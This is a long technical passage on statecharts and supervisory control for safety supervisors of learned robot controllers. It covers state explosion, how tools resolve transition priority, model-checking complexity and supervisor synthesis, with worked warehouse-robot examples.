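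A diagram with orthogonal regions needs only the sum of the regions' states, whereas the equivalent flat machine needs their product. In *On the power of cooperative concurrency*, Drusinsky and Harel (1988) compared communicating regions with two older ways of making automata smaller, nondeterminism and "pure parallelism". A nondeterministic automaton accepts an input if at least one of its possible runs succeeds, while an automaton with pure parallelism accepts only if all of its runs succeed. Each of the three features can make a description exponentially smaller, and the savings compound, so converting an automaton with all three into an ordinary deterministic one can increase its size triply exponentially. Communicating regions were the strongest of the three, because they keep an exponential advantage even when they replace one of the others.

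A running supervisor can't guess which run will succeed, so it can't use nondeterminism directly in this way. It can use orthogonal regions, for example to build a timer. Harel, Katz and colleagues (2015) explain the standard construction in *On the Succinctness of Idioms for Concurrent Programming*. Each region has two states and represents one bit of a binary number. A bit changes from 0 to 1 only when all the lower bits are 1. About log₂ n regions can count to n, and because the conditions get longer with each bit, the total size of the description is on the order of (log n)².

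Eleven two-state regions can encode the water tank's 30-minute valve timer, which has 1,800 values, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The diagram then has 22 substates, but the timer enlarges the safety game as much as before.

The construction also depends on regions being able to read each other's states. Harel and colleagues compare it with a more restricted design, in which components can only request events, wait for them or block them. The task was to accept any sequence of zeros and ones for n steps and only zeros afterwards. In the restricted design, at least one component needs on the order of n states. The components communicate only through events, and the first n events can't carry messages because each must be free to be either zero or one.

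Harel and colleagues also found counting tasks for which the design stays small despite this restriction. The restriction makes components easier to understand separately, so a designer may accept a longer description. All these results concern the examples that benefit most from each feature, so they prove that large savings are possible but don't predict the saving for a particular supervisor.

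When a notation has both reuse and concurrency, the two effects compound. If each machine has at most n states, at most w components run in parallel at any node, and the nesting depth is m, the fully expanded machine has on the order of n^(wᵐ) states, according to Yannakakis, which is doubly exponential in the depth. He adds that such a notation can describe systems with exponentially many parallel components, which he says may be unrealistic at significant sizes.

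### Removing the hierarchy but keeping the regions

A code generator can flatten a statechart without multiplying out its regions, by removing only the nesting and producing a set of simple machines that run side by side. Wąsowski gives several reasons for doing this: flat machines need very little writable memory, are easier to translate into hardware, and make it easier to estimate the longest possible reaction time. He also proved that the result can still become very large, even though the regions are not multiplied out.

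His proof uses a family of regular statecharts. Every state above the lowest level contains α regions, every region contains β states, and d is the number of levels of states. Counting each region as a state, as he does, the number of drawn states is n₁ = 1 for one level and

n_d = n_{d−1} + (αβ)^{d−2} · (α + αβ)

for each further level. The number of configurations is

R_d = β^((α^d − α)/(α − 1)).

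With two regions per state and three states per region, the number of drawn states grows from 1 with one level to 1 + 8 = 9 with two, 9 + 6 × 8 = 57 with three, and 57 + 36 × 8 = 345 with four. The exponent in the second formula becomes 2^d − 2, so three levels give 3⁶ = 729 configurations and four give 3¹⁴ = 4,782,969.

| Levels | Drawn states, including regions | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
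| 3 | 57 | 729 |
| 4 | 345 | 4,782,969 |
| 5 | 2,073 | about 206 trillion |

A two-level chart is no smaller than the list of its configurations, so the whole advantage comes from nesting regions inside regions. These charts do not reuse submachines. If all the states on a level shared one submachine, the four-level chart would need only 25 drawn states, since each new level would add 8.

To show that removing the hierarchy makes a chart's description much longer, Wąsowski gives every state in the family its own exit action, an output that the chart produces whenever it leaves that state. An arrow at the top level leaves all the active states in one step, innermost first, so each configuration produces a different sequence of outputs. The 57-state chart has 729 such sequences.

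The flat version has no exit actions, so its arrows have to produce these sequences. The tool decides which of the parallel machines acts first, and the designer can't rely on the order, so a sequence can't be split between two machines and each one needs its own arrow. The flat version therefore needs at least 729 arrows for the 57-state chart and at least 4,782,969 for the 345-state chart.

For charts of size s with α = β, the flat version grows at least as fast as 2^√s. With more regions per state, the growth can be made arbitrarily close to exponential. The result holds even if all inputs and outputs are binary.

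With message passing, the flat machines can send each other signals through a queue. One arrow can then send the required sequence of signals, and each signal triggers one exit action. The queue keeps the signals in order, so the order no longer depends on the tool. The flat version therefore needs only one arrow per exit action instead of one per sequence. For this family, its size is then linear in the size of the original chart.

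Wąsowski proved in a companion paper, *Flattening statecharts without explosions* (2004), that the growth is at most polynomial for UML statecharts in general. Programs generated with this method were faster and smaller than those from code generators that kept the hierarchy. But the queue uses writable memory, and heavy use of signals makes a model harder to verify. Wąsowski conjectured that the method wouldn't work for Harel's original statecharts, which keep pending signals in an unordered set.

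The warehouse robot avoids this explosion if its stop command produces the same output in every state. A flat version that keeps the six regions then needs 13 arrows for the stop command, compared with up to 648 when the regions are multiplied out. One arrow goes from Operating to Stopped, and the other 12 reset the substates that aren't the initial ones in their regions. The arrows for other commands and events get the extra condition that the robot is operating. If each substate had its own shutdown action and the order mattered, Wąsowski's argument would apply, and a flat version without messages could need a separate arrow for each of the 648 sequences.

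### Which transition wins?

A short description is useful only if everyone reads it the same way, and statechart tools interpret the same drawing differently. For a supervisor, the most important difference is how they handle an event that triggers both an arrow leaving an outer state and an arrow leaving a state inside it.

Suppose the robot's stop arrow leads from Operating to Stopped, and an engineer has added an arrow in the brake region from "released" to "partial" on the same event, to start slowing the robot. If the outer arrow takes priority, the robot stops, but if the inner one does, the robot only brakes gently and stays in Operating. The stop command then fails in every configuration where the brake is released, up to 216 of the 648. A test that starts with the brake partly applied wouldn't reveal the problem, because only the outer arrow would apply.

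Harel treated such a clash as a contradiction that designers should avoid and gave no rule for resolving it, but Statemate, the tool that grew out of his work, has one. According to Kästner's lecture slides *Embedded Systems* (2002–03), two transitions conflict if both would exit a common state. If the scope of one lies above the scope of the other in the hierarchy, the higher one wins. If both have the same scope, the choice is nondeterministic.

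UML gives priority to the inner transition. Jaroslav Gergic of IBM pointed out that UML 2.0 presents its state machines as a variant of Harel's, although the two have different priority rules. The Object Management Group, which maintains UML, recorded the issue in its *UML 2.2 RTF*. Stateflow, the statechart tool in MathWorks' Simulink environment, checks the outer state's outgoing transitions first, so its result here matches Statemate's.

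| Rules | Inner and outer arrow on the same event | Two regions react to the same event |
|---|---|---|
| Harel, 1987 | contradiction, to be avoided | both act at the same time |
| Statemate | outer arrow wins | both act in the same step |
| UML | inner arrow wins | both act, in no defined order |
| Stateflow | outer arrow wins | regions act one after another, in a set order |

Inner priority is convenient in ordinary software because it lets a designer refine a general reaction for a special case. Outer priority suits an override because nothing inside a state can prevent the system from leaving it. An engineer who moves a supervisor from Stateflow to a UML tool could lose the override without changing the drawing. The safest solution is to prevent the two arrows from ever applying together, by removing the inner one or giving it a condition that excludes the stop event.

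The name of the notation may not be enough to determine how a chart behaves. In *The Rhapsody Semantics of Statecharts*, Harel and Kugler describe a later tool whose rules differ from Statemate's and that gave UML many of its fundamentals. *New Unclarities in the Semantics of UML State Machines* lists 29 trouble spots in UML 2.0 and concludes that the standard's treatment of history and priority needs reconsidering. Broadcast can also make behavior ambiguous. Harel gives a small chart with three regions in which a single event could plausibly lead to any of four configurations, and he expects that a loop of events triggering each other would have to count as undefined.

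Priority rules do not help when two regions command the same actuator. Suppose the battery becomes critical in the same step that the radio link fails. The battery region sets the motor to a slow speed so the robot can reach its charger, and the radio region sets the speed to zero. The two arrows leave different states, so they don't conflict in Kästner's sense, and both take effect. If the tool handles the regions one after another, the last command decides whether the robot moves. Stateflow sets that order, so an engineer can check it, but in UML it may vary between tools.

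A more reliable design gives each actuator to a single region. In the robot, only the brake region would control the brake, and the conditions on its arrows would refer to the other regions. For example, they would require "full" whenever the link or the robot's position is lost. If several conditions apply at once, the brake region takes the strictest. This makes the conditions longer but adds no substates, and the description then includes the priority between the battery and the radio link, so a reviewer can check it.

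## Does a shorter description make a supervisor easier to check?

A person can review a drawing of 18 substates far more easily than a table of 648 configurations, but a verification tool still has to establish what the supervisor does in every reachable configuration. Whether the short description helps the tool depends on what made it short. The search can be about as short as the description if the description reuses nested submachines, but it may have to cover every combination of substates across the regions if the description uses orthogonal regions.

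Model checking is the standard automatic method. A model checker takes a finite model and a property, explores every reachable state, and either confirms the property or returns a sequence of steps that violates it.

### Five checks

| Check | What the tool looks for | Type of question |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe configuration | a path to a collision | reachability |
| A safe action always exists | a path to a state in which the supervisor allows nothing | reachability |
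| No conflicting commands | a path to a step in which two regions send one actuator different commands | reachability |
| The stop state stays available | a reachable state from which no path leads to Stopped | branching time |
| No flipping back and forth | a loop in which control keeps changing hands | cycle detection |

A tool can turn conflicting commands into a reachability question by adding an observer, a small machine that monitors the others and raises a flag when something goes wrong. *Model Checking of Statechart Models Survey and Research Directions* (Bhaduri and Ramesh, 2008) describes a commercial verification environment for Statemate that does this automatically. It reports when two conflicting transitions become active together, when two parts of the chart write to the same data item in one step, and when one part reads an item while another writes to it. The check for double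 writes would catch the clash between the warehouse robot's battery and radio regions.

Ready-made checks don't cover the whole list. *LLM-based Framework for Generating and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts* (2026), which concerns a formalism for discrete-event simulation, uses a model checker to test two basic properties. The model must never deadlock, meaning reach a state in which nothing more can happen, and every phase must be reachable from the initial state. A faulty supervisor can pass both checks. If it blocks every action while an obstacle keeps moving, the model as a whole is not deadlocked, so the first check passes. The second check can show that Stopped is reachable from the initial state, but this doesn't prove that it is reachable from every other state.

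The check on the stop state needs a logic that can describe the different futures possible from a state. In computation tree logic (CTL), engineers write the check as AG EF stopped, meaning that from every reachable state (AG) some path leads to Stopped (EF). This finds traps, but a state passes if even one sequence of inputs leads from it to Stopped. A supervisor should also satisfy a stricter requirement, a safety specification that the robot is in Stopped one step after any stop command.

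Control may switch back and forth between the learned controller and a backup controller near the edge of the safe region. The backup slows the robot, the supervisor hands control back, the learned controller accelerates, and the backup takes over again. A tool can search for loops that contain a takeover, but a robot that works for long enough will go through such loops even if nothing is wrong. A requirement with a time limit, such as "at most one takeover in any 20 steps", is more useful. This is also a safety specification, and its countdown can multiply the number of states by 20.

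### How a search can reuse nested machines

Yannakakis reports that, for machines with nesting but no regions, a tool can decide reachability in time linear in the size of the description, even if the flat machine is exponentially larger. *Model Checking of Hierarchical State Machines*, by Alur and Yannakakis, gives the algorithm.

The program's top-level machine has the states "start", "success" and "abort", and two boxes, "try 1" and "try 2". Both boxes refer to one submachine with six states: send, wait, timeout, ack, ok and fail. The submachine exits through "ok" if a matching acknowledgement arrives, and through "fail" if time runs out or the acknowledgement doesn't match. The search goes as follows:

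1. From "start" it reaches "try 1". It has not seen the submachine before, so it enters at "send" and explores all six states.
2. It records that both exits can be reached from the entry.
3. Back in the top-level machine, it follows the arrow from "ok" to "success" and the arrow from "fail" to "try 2".
4. The box "try 2" refers to the submachine it has already explored, so it doesn't go in again. It looks up the recorded exits and continues to "success" and "abort".

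The search visits 11 items, five in the top-level machine and six in the submachine, while the flat machine has 15 states. With ten attempts instead of two, the search would visit 19 items and the flat machine would have 63 states. The difference can be much larger with deeper nesting. The same method would go through each level of the 20-level counter only once, although the flat counter has more than a million steps.

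Nesting shortens the search only when boxes share a submachine. Otherwise it removes only arrows, and the search still has to visit every flat state. Common statechart notations don't generally allow this sharing, so their users gain little from this result.

The property also must not depend on which box is active. Suppose the warehouse robot runs the same reconnection routine from several places, and the routine lets the robot creep forward, which is dangerous only next to an obstacle. The search records only that creeping can happen somewhere in the routine. To distinguish the safe case from the dangerous one, the engineer has to make a separate copy of the routine for each, and the search explores every copy.

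Checking that Stopped is always reachable is harder for a related reason. The same inner state may have a path to Stopped in one box and none in another, depending on where the exits lead. Alur and Yannakakis give an algorithm whose running time is proportional to

|K| · 2^(|φ|·d),

where |K| is the size of the description, |φ| the length of the formula and d the largest number of exits of any submachine. For a formula of length 3, the second factor is 2³ = 8 with one exit and 2¹² = 4,096 with four. An arrow from the border of an outer state, such as the stop arrow, can count as an additional exit. Designers who want to use this method therefore have a reason to keep the number of exits small.

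Searching for loops takes linear time again. Whenever the main search is about to leave a state that contains a takeover, a second search starts there and looks for a way back to the path that led to it.

### What orthogonal regions add

Alur and Yannakakis use a digital clock to show how much reuse can shorten a description. The top-level machine has 24 boxes for the hours, which all refer to one machine with 60 boxes for the minutes. Those 60 boxes all refer to one machine with 60 states for the seconds. This description has 24 + 60 + 60 = 144 vertices, while the flat machine has 24 × 60 × 60 = 86,400. A designer could also describe the clock as three machines that run in parallel, again with 144 states in total. But Alur and Yannakakis note that the analysis then has to build the product of the three machines, which has 86,400 states. The tool therefore has to explore 600 times as much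 for the parallel description as for the hierarchical one, although the two are equally short.

For the general case, Yannakakis classifies the problem by the memory it needs. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any of these, and all known algorithms for it take exponential time in the worst case. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. In the table, n is the largest number of states in any one machine, m is the nesting depth, and w is the largest number of machines that run in parallel at one place.

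| Structure | Flat states, at most on the order of | Deciding whether a state is reachable |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary machine | n | linear time |
| nesting only | nᵐ | linear time in the description |
| parallel machines at the top, nesting inside each | n^(mw) | PSPACE-complete |
| nesting and parallel machines mixed freely | n^(wᵐ) | EXPSPACE-complete |

The problem is PSPACE-complete even for ordinary deterministic machines running in parallel without nesting, so removing the nested states from a supervisor with many regions would not bring the problem back to linear time.

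Yannakakis also identifies a more tractable case, which he calls "well-structured". In this case, events inside a nested machine stay hidden from the machines running in parallel with the outer one, so only the top level of each component communicates. Deciding reachability then takes polynomial memory, and time on the order of k·nʷ, where k is the number of places where the description nests machines or combines them in parallel. With k = 10, n = 5 and w = 3, this is 10 × 5³ = 1,250, whereas the bound on the flat machine at nesting depth 3 is 5²⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁸.

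By default, a statechart broadcasts events to every region at every level, so it doesn't hide them. A team could adopt the restriction as a design rule, so that a reconnection routine nested in the radio region, for example, never exchanges events with the brake region directly. The exponent w would remain. The warehouse robot's six regions already satisfy the restriction because they contain no nested machines, but a tool still has to check their product.

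The EXPSPACE result probably overstates how hard ordinary statecharts are to check. Yannakakis says it may be too pessimistic, because the proofs rely on the exponentially many parallel components that reuse makes possible. For example, if each level runs two copies of the level below in parallel, 20 levels give 2²⁰ components, which is more than a million.

A tree-shaped statechart, in which each region is drawn separately, can't do this. It never has more active regions than the drawing contains, so a tool can describe any configuration by naming at most one state per region. This puts reachability in PSPACE if all variables have finite ranges. That worst-case bound doesn't predict how long a particular chart will take, and an ordinary computer can search 648 configurations almost instantly.

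### The environment multiplies everything

The supervisor is often the smaller part of the model. Suppose the warehouse floor has 100 × 100 positions and the robot can face in 8 directions, so that the environment has 80,000 states. Together with the supervisor's 648 configurations, this gives

648 × 100 × 100 × 8 = 51,840,000

combinations. A supervisor with a single configuration would still leave 80,000. Making the grid twice as fine in both directions raises the total to about 207 million, and adding a second robot with its own position and heading to the original model raises it to more than 4 trillion. A seventh region with three substates would only triple it.

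These products are upper limits, and the environment may rule out many combinations. If the obstacles never move and the obstacle region always matches the sensor reading, the robot's position and heading determine that region's substate. The other five regions have 162 combinations of substates, so at most 162 × 80,000 = 12,960,000 combinations can occur overall.

Some checks don't need the environment. To look for conflicting commands, the tool can let every sensor take any value at any time and search only the supervisor's 648 configurations and its Stopped state. If it finds no conflict, there is none in the real environment, because the environment can only limit which readings occur. This method doesn't work for collisions, since a sensor that can take any value can jump straight to "touching". It can also give false assurance about the Stopped state, because the path the tool finds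 may depend on a reading that never occurs.

Engineers can also exclude combinations of modes by hand. *Model checking of spacecraft operational designs* (Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets them declare that certain modes must not be active together, such as a spacecraft in operation with its payload switched off. The tool removes these states before it searches. The method assumes that something in the real spacecraft strictly prevents them. This assumption may be circular when checking a supervisor, because the supervisor is usually what must prevent unsafe combinations.

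### Searching without listing every state

Explicit-state model checkers store each reachable state separately. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026) reviews their use on consensus protocols, which let computers in a network agree on a value, and finds that exponential growth in the number of states often limits them to protocols with four participants or fewer. Protocol participants exchange many messages, so this limit doesn't apply directly to a supervisor with six simple regions, but checking several robots that communicate could run into similar growth.

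Symbolic model checking works with whole sets of states. The tool encodes each state in bits and describes a set by a Boolean function that is true for exactly the states in it. The warehouse robot needs 12 bits for the supervisor (11 for the six regions and one for Operating or Stopped) and 17 for the environment. A binary decision diagram represents the function as a graph that tests one bit at a time, merges identical parts and leaves out tests that make no difference. For example, "the brake is full" is true in 17,280,000 of the 51,840,000 combinations, but its diagram tests only three bits. The tool starts with the set containing only the initial state, adds every state reachable in one step, and repeats this until the set stops growing.

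These diagrams stay small only if the sets have a simple structure and the bits are in a good order. Suppose the check is that two robots are never in the same row, and each row number has 7 bits. A diagram that compares the numbers bit by bit has 23 nodes, while one that reads the whole first number before the second has 383. With 20-bit numbers, the two diagrams have 62 and 3,145,727 nodes.

Engineers typically translate a statechart for such a tool by using one variable for each region and each nested machine, so the input stays roughly as short as the chart. Bhaduri and Ramesh report that most of the statechart verifiers they surveyed lose the nesting in this translation. The regions remain separate variables, but each reachable state is still a combination of their values. SMV, a symbolic model checker, accepts input arranged in modules but internally expands them into one flat transition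 system. Bhaduri and Ramesh consider it unclear how far decision diagrams can avoid state explosion for statecharts.

Partial-order reduction saves work when components act one at a time and the order makes no difference. If six regions each make one independent move, there are 6! = 720 possible orders, which pass through 2⁶ = 64 configurations. If the order also doesn't affect whether the property holds, checking one order is enough, and it passes through only 7 configurations. SPIN, an explicit-state model checker, uses this method.

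The reduction helps less when a supervisor's regions depend on each other. In the safer design for the warehouse robot, the brake region reads the state of other regions, so the tool has to account for the order in which the brake region and those regions move. Under Statemate's rules, all the regions react in the same step, so the reduction has no alternative orders to remove.

### Tools that use the hierarchy

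*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Hierarchic Reactive Machines*, by Alur, Grosu and McDougall, presents a search that keeps the nested structure. Its notation resembles statecharts, but arrows may enter and leave a nested machine only at declared points, and variables can be local to it. The search doesn't have to store a machine's local variables while that machine is inactive, and it can reuse an earlier result when it reaches a second copy of a machine in an equivalent context.

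Bhaduri and Ramesh explain that the method is hard to apply to ordinary statecharts because arrows can cross several levels and all variables are global. The notation also gives inner arrows priority over outer ones, as UML does. Statemate's outer priority suits an override such as the stop command, but it breaks the separation on which the method relies. A designer may therefore have to choose between outer priority and an easier check. Bhaduri and Ramesh add that Alur and colleagues described the experimental evidence for their own approach as small.

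In *Exploiting Hierarchy in the Abstraction-Based Verification of Statecharts Using SMT Solvers*, Czipó, Hajdu and colleagues (2017) use nesting to decide how much detail to examine. Their tool encodes the statechart as a formula for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula, which may include arithmetic, has a solution. Each region has its own group of bits, and each level of nesting has its own section, so the tool can ignore a state's interior by leaving the later bits unconstrained.

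The tool first treats every top-level state as if it had nothing inside. This simplified chart can do everything the real one can, and possibly more, so if it can't reach an unsafe configuration, the real chart is safe too. If the tool finds a path to an unsafe configuration, it checks whether that path also exists in the real chart. If it doesn't, the tool opens one more level of the states where the path fails and tries again. A second version also ignores most variables at first and brings them back only when opening more states doesn't help.

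Czipó and colleagues tested the tool on part of the safety logic of a power plant. The chart had 27 states on three levels, 9 regions, 16 variables and 27 transitions. They compared four search methods. One, bounded model checking, looks for violations within a fixed number of steps, and the other three explore configurations with the solver's help. The table gives the results for one setting of the plant's counters.

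| Search method | Simplifying states only | Simplifying states and variables |
|---|---|---|
| exploration, one configuration per query | 1,250 s | 8.9 s |
| exploration, many at once, reusing solver work | 1,399 s | 37.8 s |
| exploration, many at once, without reuse | timed out | 48.4 s |
| bounded model checking | 211 s | 77.5 s |

The explorations examined at most 1,484 configurations in a round with both simplifications, while the two that finished with states alone examined up to 17,036. Leaving out variables made the fastest exploration about 140 times faster, so much of the difficulty came from the variables, which the drawing of states and regions hardly shows. The experiment can't show how much the nesting contributed, because every version used it. It also covers only one chart, and Czipó and colleagues didn't compare their tool with others.

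The tool's rules for transitions also affect what a proof means for a supervisor. Transitions have no priority, so when an inner and an outer transition could both fire, the tool considers both possibilities. A safety proof therefore covers either priority rule, although the tool may report violations that the real rule would prevent. Only one transition fires at a time, and it uses up the event that triggered it, so if two regions are supposed to react to the same stop command, an engineer would have to model this separately.

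More recent work focuses on machines that run in parallel. Chrszon and colleagues built a model of a satellite's operating modes with an adjustable number of state machines, which could be independent, act in step, or send messages through buffers of increasing size. They translated the model automatically for several model checkers and measured the time and memory each needed to find deadlocks and livelocks. They used only reductions that don't require a verification expert, and they describe the results as promising for early spacecraft design. According to an earlier study they cite, a few minutes per check is practical in that setting. The individual machines contain no nested ones, so the study provides evidence about regions but not about whether nesting helps.

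The *Gamma Statechart Composition Framework*, from Budapest University of Technology and Economics, lets engineers translate a single statechart or a network of them for several model checkers, including SPIN and SMV. This is useful because it's hard to predict which method will suit a given chart.

*AS2FM* (2025) replaces exhaustive search with statistical model checking, which simulates many random runs and estimates how often a property fails. It translates the state machines of robots that use ROS 2, a common robotics software framework, into a form suitable for this method. The number of runs needed depends on the required precision, not on the number of states. By a standard bound, 18,445 runs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whether the model has 648 states or 51 million. But a failure that occurs once in a million runs has less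 than a 2% chance of appearing in this sample. The method can therefore estimate how often a supervisor intervenes, but it can't prove that collisions are unreachable.

### Checking a supervisor and synthesising one

When a tool checks a finished supervisor, the supervisor's responses are fixed, while the learned controller and the environment may do anything the model permits. The tool only has to determine whether some sequence of their choices leads to a violation. In synthesis, the tool also has to choose the supervisor's responses, which turns the reachability question into a game.

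On a flat machine, a tool can solve both reachability and two-player reachability games in linear time, but the two problems differ in difficulty. A reachability search needs very little memory, because it can in principle guess its path and store only its current state. Deciding who wins a two-player reachability game is P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time.

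Alur and Yannakakis use such games to show that searching a nested machine is also P-complete. For each position in the game, they build a submachine with one entry and one exit. A path to the exit can go through the submachine of either possible next position if it is the first player's turn, but must go through both, one after the other, if it is the opponent's. They limit the nesting depth to the number of positions, because a player who can win at all can win within that many moves. The exit of the outermost submachine is then reachable exactly when the first player can force a win. One can therefore solve a game on a flat machine with a plain search of a nested machine whose size grows with the square of the game's size.

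The gap between checking a supervisor and solving the corresponding safety game widens when regions keep the description short. Checking is then PSPACE-complete, while solving the game is EXPTIME-complete in general. EXPTIME-complete problems provably need more than polynomial time. Most researchers expect that PSPACE-complete problems do too, but nobody has proved it.

Synthesis can also make the later check easier. If the synthesis tool outputs the winning region along with the shield, a separate checker can verify the shield without searching for paths. It only needs to confirm that the region contains the initial state and no violations, that the shield allows at least one action in every state of the region, and that no allowed action can lead out of the region.

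For a simple rule, the checker may not have to go through the states. The corridor robot's shield permits speed v only if the distance d is greater than v(v + 1)/2. After the robot moves, its distance is d − v, which is greater than v(v + 1)/2 − v = v(v − 1)/2. It therefore hasn't touched the wall, and at the next step it can brake to speed v − 1, or stay where it is if v = 0. This algebra proves the rule safe for any corridor length and top speed.

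## Can supervisors be synthesised on structured models?

Tools can synthesise supervisors on models built from nested states and orthogonal regions, and researchers report doing so for models with 10²⁴ states. In the worst case, the computational effort still grows exponentially with the number of components. Most of this work comes from supervisory control theory, which control engineers have developed since the 1980s for systems such as factories and traffic networks.

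### Controllable and uncontrollable events

The theory describes a system by its events, such as "a part arrives" or "a machine breaks down", which occur one at a time. Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. After each event, the supervisor decides which controllable events may come next, but it can't force any event to happen.

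In a shielded system, the learned controller's actions are controllable because the shield can block them, and the environment's moves are uncontrollable. Each time step becomes two events, an action and the environment's response. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2017) introduces supervisory control theory and compares it with the game-based synthesis that shields use. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies the theory to software agents built on language models, treating the agent's requests as controllable and their outcomes as uncontrollable.

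In supervisory control theory, as in shield synthesis, the goal is to find the most permissive supervisor. Ramadge and Wonham show that there is exactly one largest behaviour that a supervisor can enforce within a given specification, because a supervisor can also enforce the union of the behaviours that any two correct supervisors allow.

The theory also requires a supervisor to be nonblocking. Designers mark the states in which a task is complete, and a marked state must remain reachable from every state the system can reach. The check that the warehouse robot can always reach Stopped has the same form. Corsi and colleagues also use the term nonblocking, but they require only that some action remains allowed, which is usually a weaker condition. If home is the only marked state, a robot that can drive in circles forever but never get home meets their requirement but not Ramadge and Wonham's.

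Even so, a nonblocking supervisor doesn't guarantee that the robot finishes its task. The learned controller may never choose the path home, and the path may depend on an uncontrollable event, such as someone opening a door.

### A computation on five states

Suppose a robot collects parcels in an aisle and brings them to a dock. An annex next to the aisle has a door that can close by itself.

| State | Controllable events | Uncontrollable events |
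|---|---|---|
| dock (marked) | go out → aisle | none |
| aisle | return → dock; enter → annex | none |
| annex | leave → aisle | door closes → locked in |
| locked in | circle → locked in; push the door → collision | none |
| collision | none | none |

A pure safety game removes only the collision state. In each of the other four states the robot has a safe action, so the most permissive shield blocks only pushing the door. It lets the robot enter the annex, where the robot may circle forever.

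To find the most permissive nonblocking supervisor, the tool starts with the set X of all states that violate nothing and repeats two steps:

1. Keep only the states from which some path inside X leads to a marked state. Call this set Z.
2. Remove from Z every state with an uncontrollable event that leads outside Z. The result is the new X.

At the start, X contains the dock, the aisle, the annex and "locked in". Step 1 removes "locked in" because no path leads from there to the dock. Step 2 removes the annex because the supervisor can't stop the door from closing. The next round removes nothing, so the supervisor permits trips between the dock and the aisle and disables "enter".

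The tool has to repeat both steps because removing a state for one reason can cut off another state's path back to the dock. If the aisle's only such path led through the annex, the second round would remove the aisle as well, and the supervisor would have to keep the robot at the dock.

This method can also solve the ordinary safety game. If the designers mark only the moments between an action and the environment's response, "nonblocking" means that every remaining state has at least one allowed action, which is the shield's rule.

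For a system with m states and a specification with n states, Ramadge and Wonham's algorithm takes at most mn rounds and runs in time polynomial in m and n. The resulting supervisor can be much smaller than the model. In one of their examples, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms, each using its own doors. The supervisor can lock every door but one. It must keep the animals out of the same room while ensuring that they can always return to their starting rooms. The model has 25 combinations of rooms, but after simplification the supervisor needs only two states. If one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor locks the other in until the first returns.

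### Many components, and supervisors that block each other

As with safety games, "polynomial" means polynomial in the size of the flat machine. In *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework*, Gohari and Wonham (2000) report that a polynomial-time algorithm is very unlikely to exist for systems with m components running in parallel, or for n specifications that must all hold. They conclude that synthesis cannot, in general, avoid constructing a state space exponential in m + n.

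*PSPACE-completeness of modular supervisory control problems* (2005), by Rohloff and Lafortune, shows that deciding whether any supervisor can achieve a given specification on a system made of several modules is PSPACE-complete. This problem looks easier than the general safety game on parallel components, which is EXPTIME-complete. A likely reason is that a supervisor is allowed to halt the system. For safety specifications, Ramadge and Wonham prove that a supervisor can produce exactly the specified behaviour if and only if no uncontrollable event leads out of it. A tool can test this with a plain search, without choosing responses.

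One way to reduce the work is to compute a separate supervisor for each requirement and run them all in parallel, so that an event can occur only if every supervisor allows it. For two specifications with n states each and a system with m states, Ramadge and Wonham estimate that checking the specifications together takes on the order of n²m steps, while checking each one separately takes on the order of nm. With n = 100 and m = 1,000, that is about 10 million steps together or 200,000 in total separately.

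However, supervisors that are each correct can block the system when they run together. Suppose robot A needs a lift and then a narrow corridor, while robot B needs the corridor and then the lift. Each robot holds the first resource it takes until it has finished with both. One supervisor allows only one robot at a time to hold the lift, and another does the same for the corridor. If A takes the lift and B takes the corridor, neither robot can continue.

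Each supervisor is nonblocking on its own. If A holds the lift and B holds the corridor, the lift supervisor alone lets A drive into the corridor, finish and release the lift. With both supervisors running, A waits for the corridor and B waits for the lift, so neither can ever move.

Each robot is idle, holding one resource or holding both, which gives nine joint states. The two rules exclude three of them, and one of the remaining six is the deadlock. A single supervisor computed for both rules also excludes the deadlock. If A holds the lift, the supervisor doesn't let B enter the corridor, although neither rule alone forbids B from entering.

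Ramadge and Wonham show that two nonblocking supervisors stay nonblocking together if and only if every partial sequence of events that both allow can continue to a completed task that both allow. Pure safety specifications always meet this condition, because every safe sequence counts as complete, even one that ends in a standstill. This is little help to a shield, which must issue an action at every step, because the two supervisors may allow no action in common.

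Making sure all the supervisors work together can again take exponential effort, as Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) point out in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*. Rohloff and Lafortune (2002) write that checking a system module by module may save little time but could save a lot of memory.

Modular supervisors are also easier to change. Ju and Son (2020), in *A Hybrid Systems-Based Hierarchical Control Architecture for Heterogeneous Field Robot Teams*, chose them over a central supervisor for teams of flying and ground robots, arguing that they scale better and are easier to maintain. The robot teams met their specifications in simulation. The supervisors sat above conventional controllers that handled motion and obstacle avoidance, as a shield sits above a learned controller.

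### State tree structures

State tree structures adapt statecharts to supervisory control. In *Nonblocking supervisory control of state tree structures*, Ma and Wonham (2006) noted that nonblocking supervisory control is NP-hard and proposed these structures to manage state explosion.

The tree has OR nodes for nested states and AND nodes for orthogonal regions. Choosing one child at each active OR node, from the top of the tree down, gives one configuration. Small state machines attached to the OR nodes describe the transitions between their children, and an event that several regions share triggers a transition in all of them at once. Designers can describe forbidden situations as partial configurations, such as "obstacle touching, brake released", without listing the states of the other regions.

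For synthesis, a tool turns the tree into a formula. Each OR node has a variable whose value names its active child, and the formula for the valid configurations follows the tree:

- For a state with nothing inside, the formula is "true".
- For an OR node with variable v, it is (v = first child, and the first child's formula) or (v = next child, and that child's formula), and so on.
- For an AND node, it is the formulas of all the regions joined by "and".

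For the warehouse robot, the formula has seven variables and covers all 649 configurations. A binary decision diagram can represent it with 12 bits.

The supervisor has one such diagram for each controllable event, and the diagram is true in the configurations where the supervisor allows that event. Suppose the robot may accelerate only if it is in automatic mode with no obstacle in range, a good position estimate and the brake released. These conditions hold in 9 of the 649 configurations, since the battery and the radio link can be in any state. A table would need 649 entries, but the diagram tests only 8 bits. Wonham and colleagues compare storing a supervisor this way to writing a number in decimal digits instead of as a row of that many ones.

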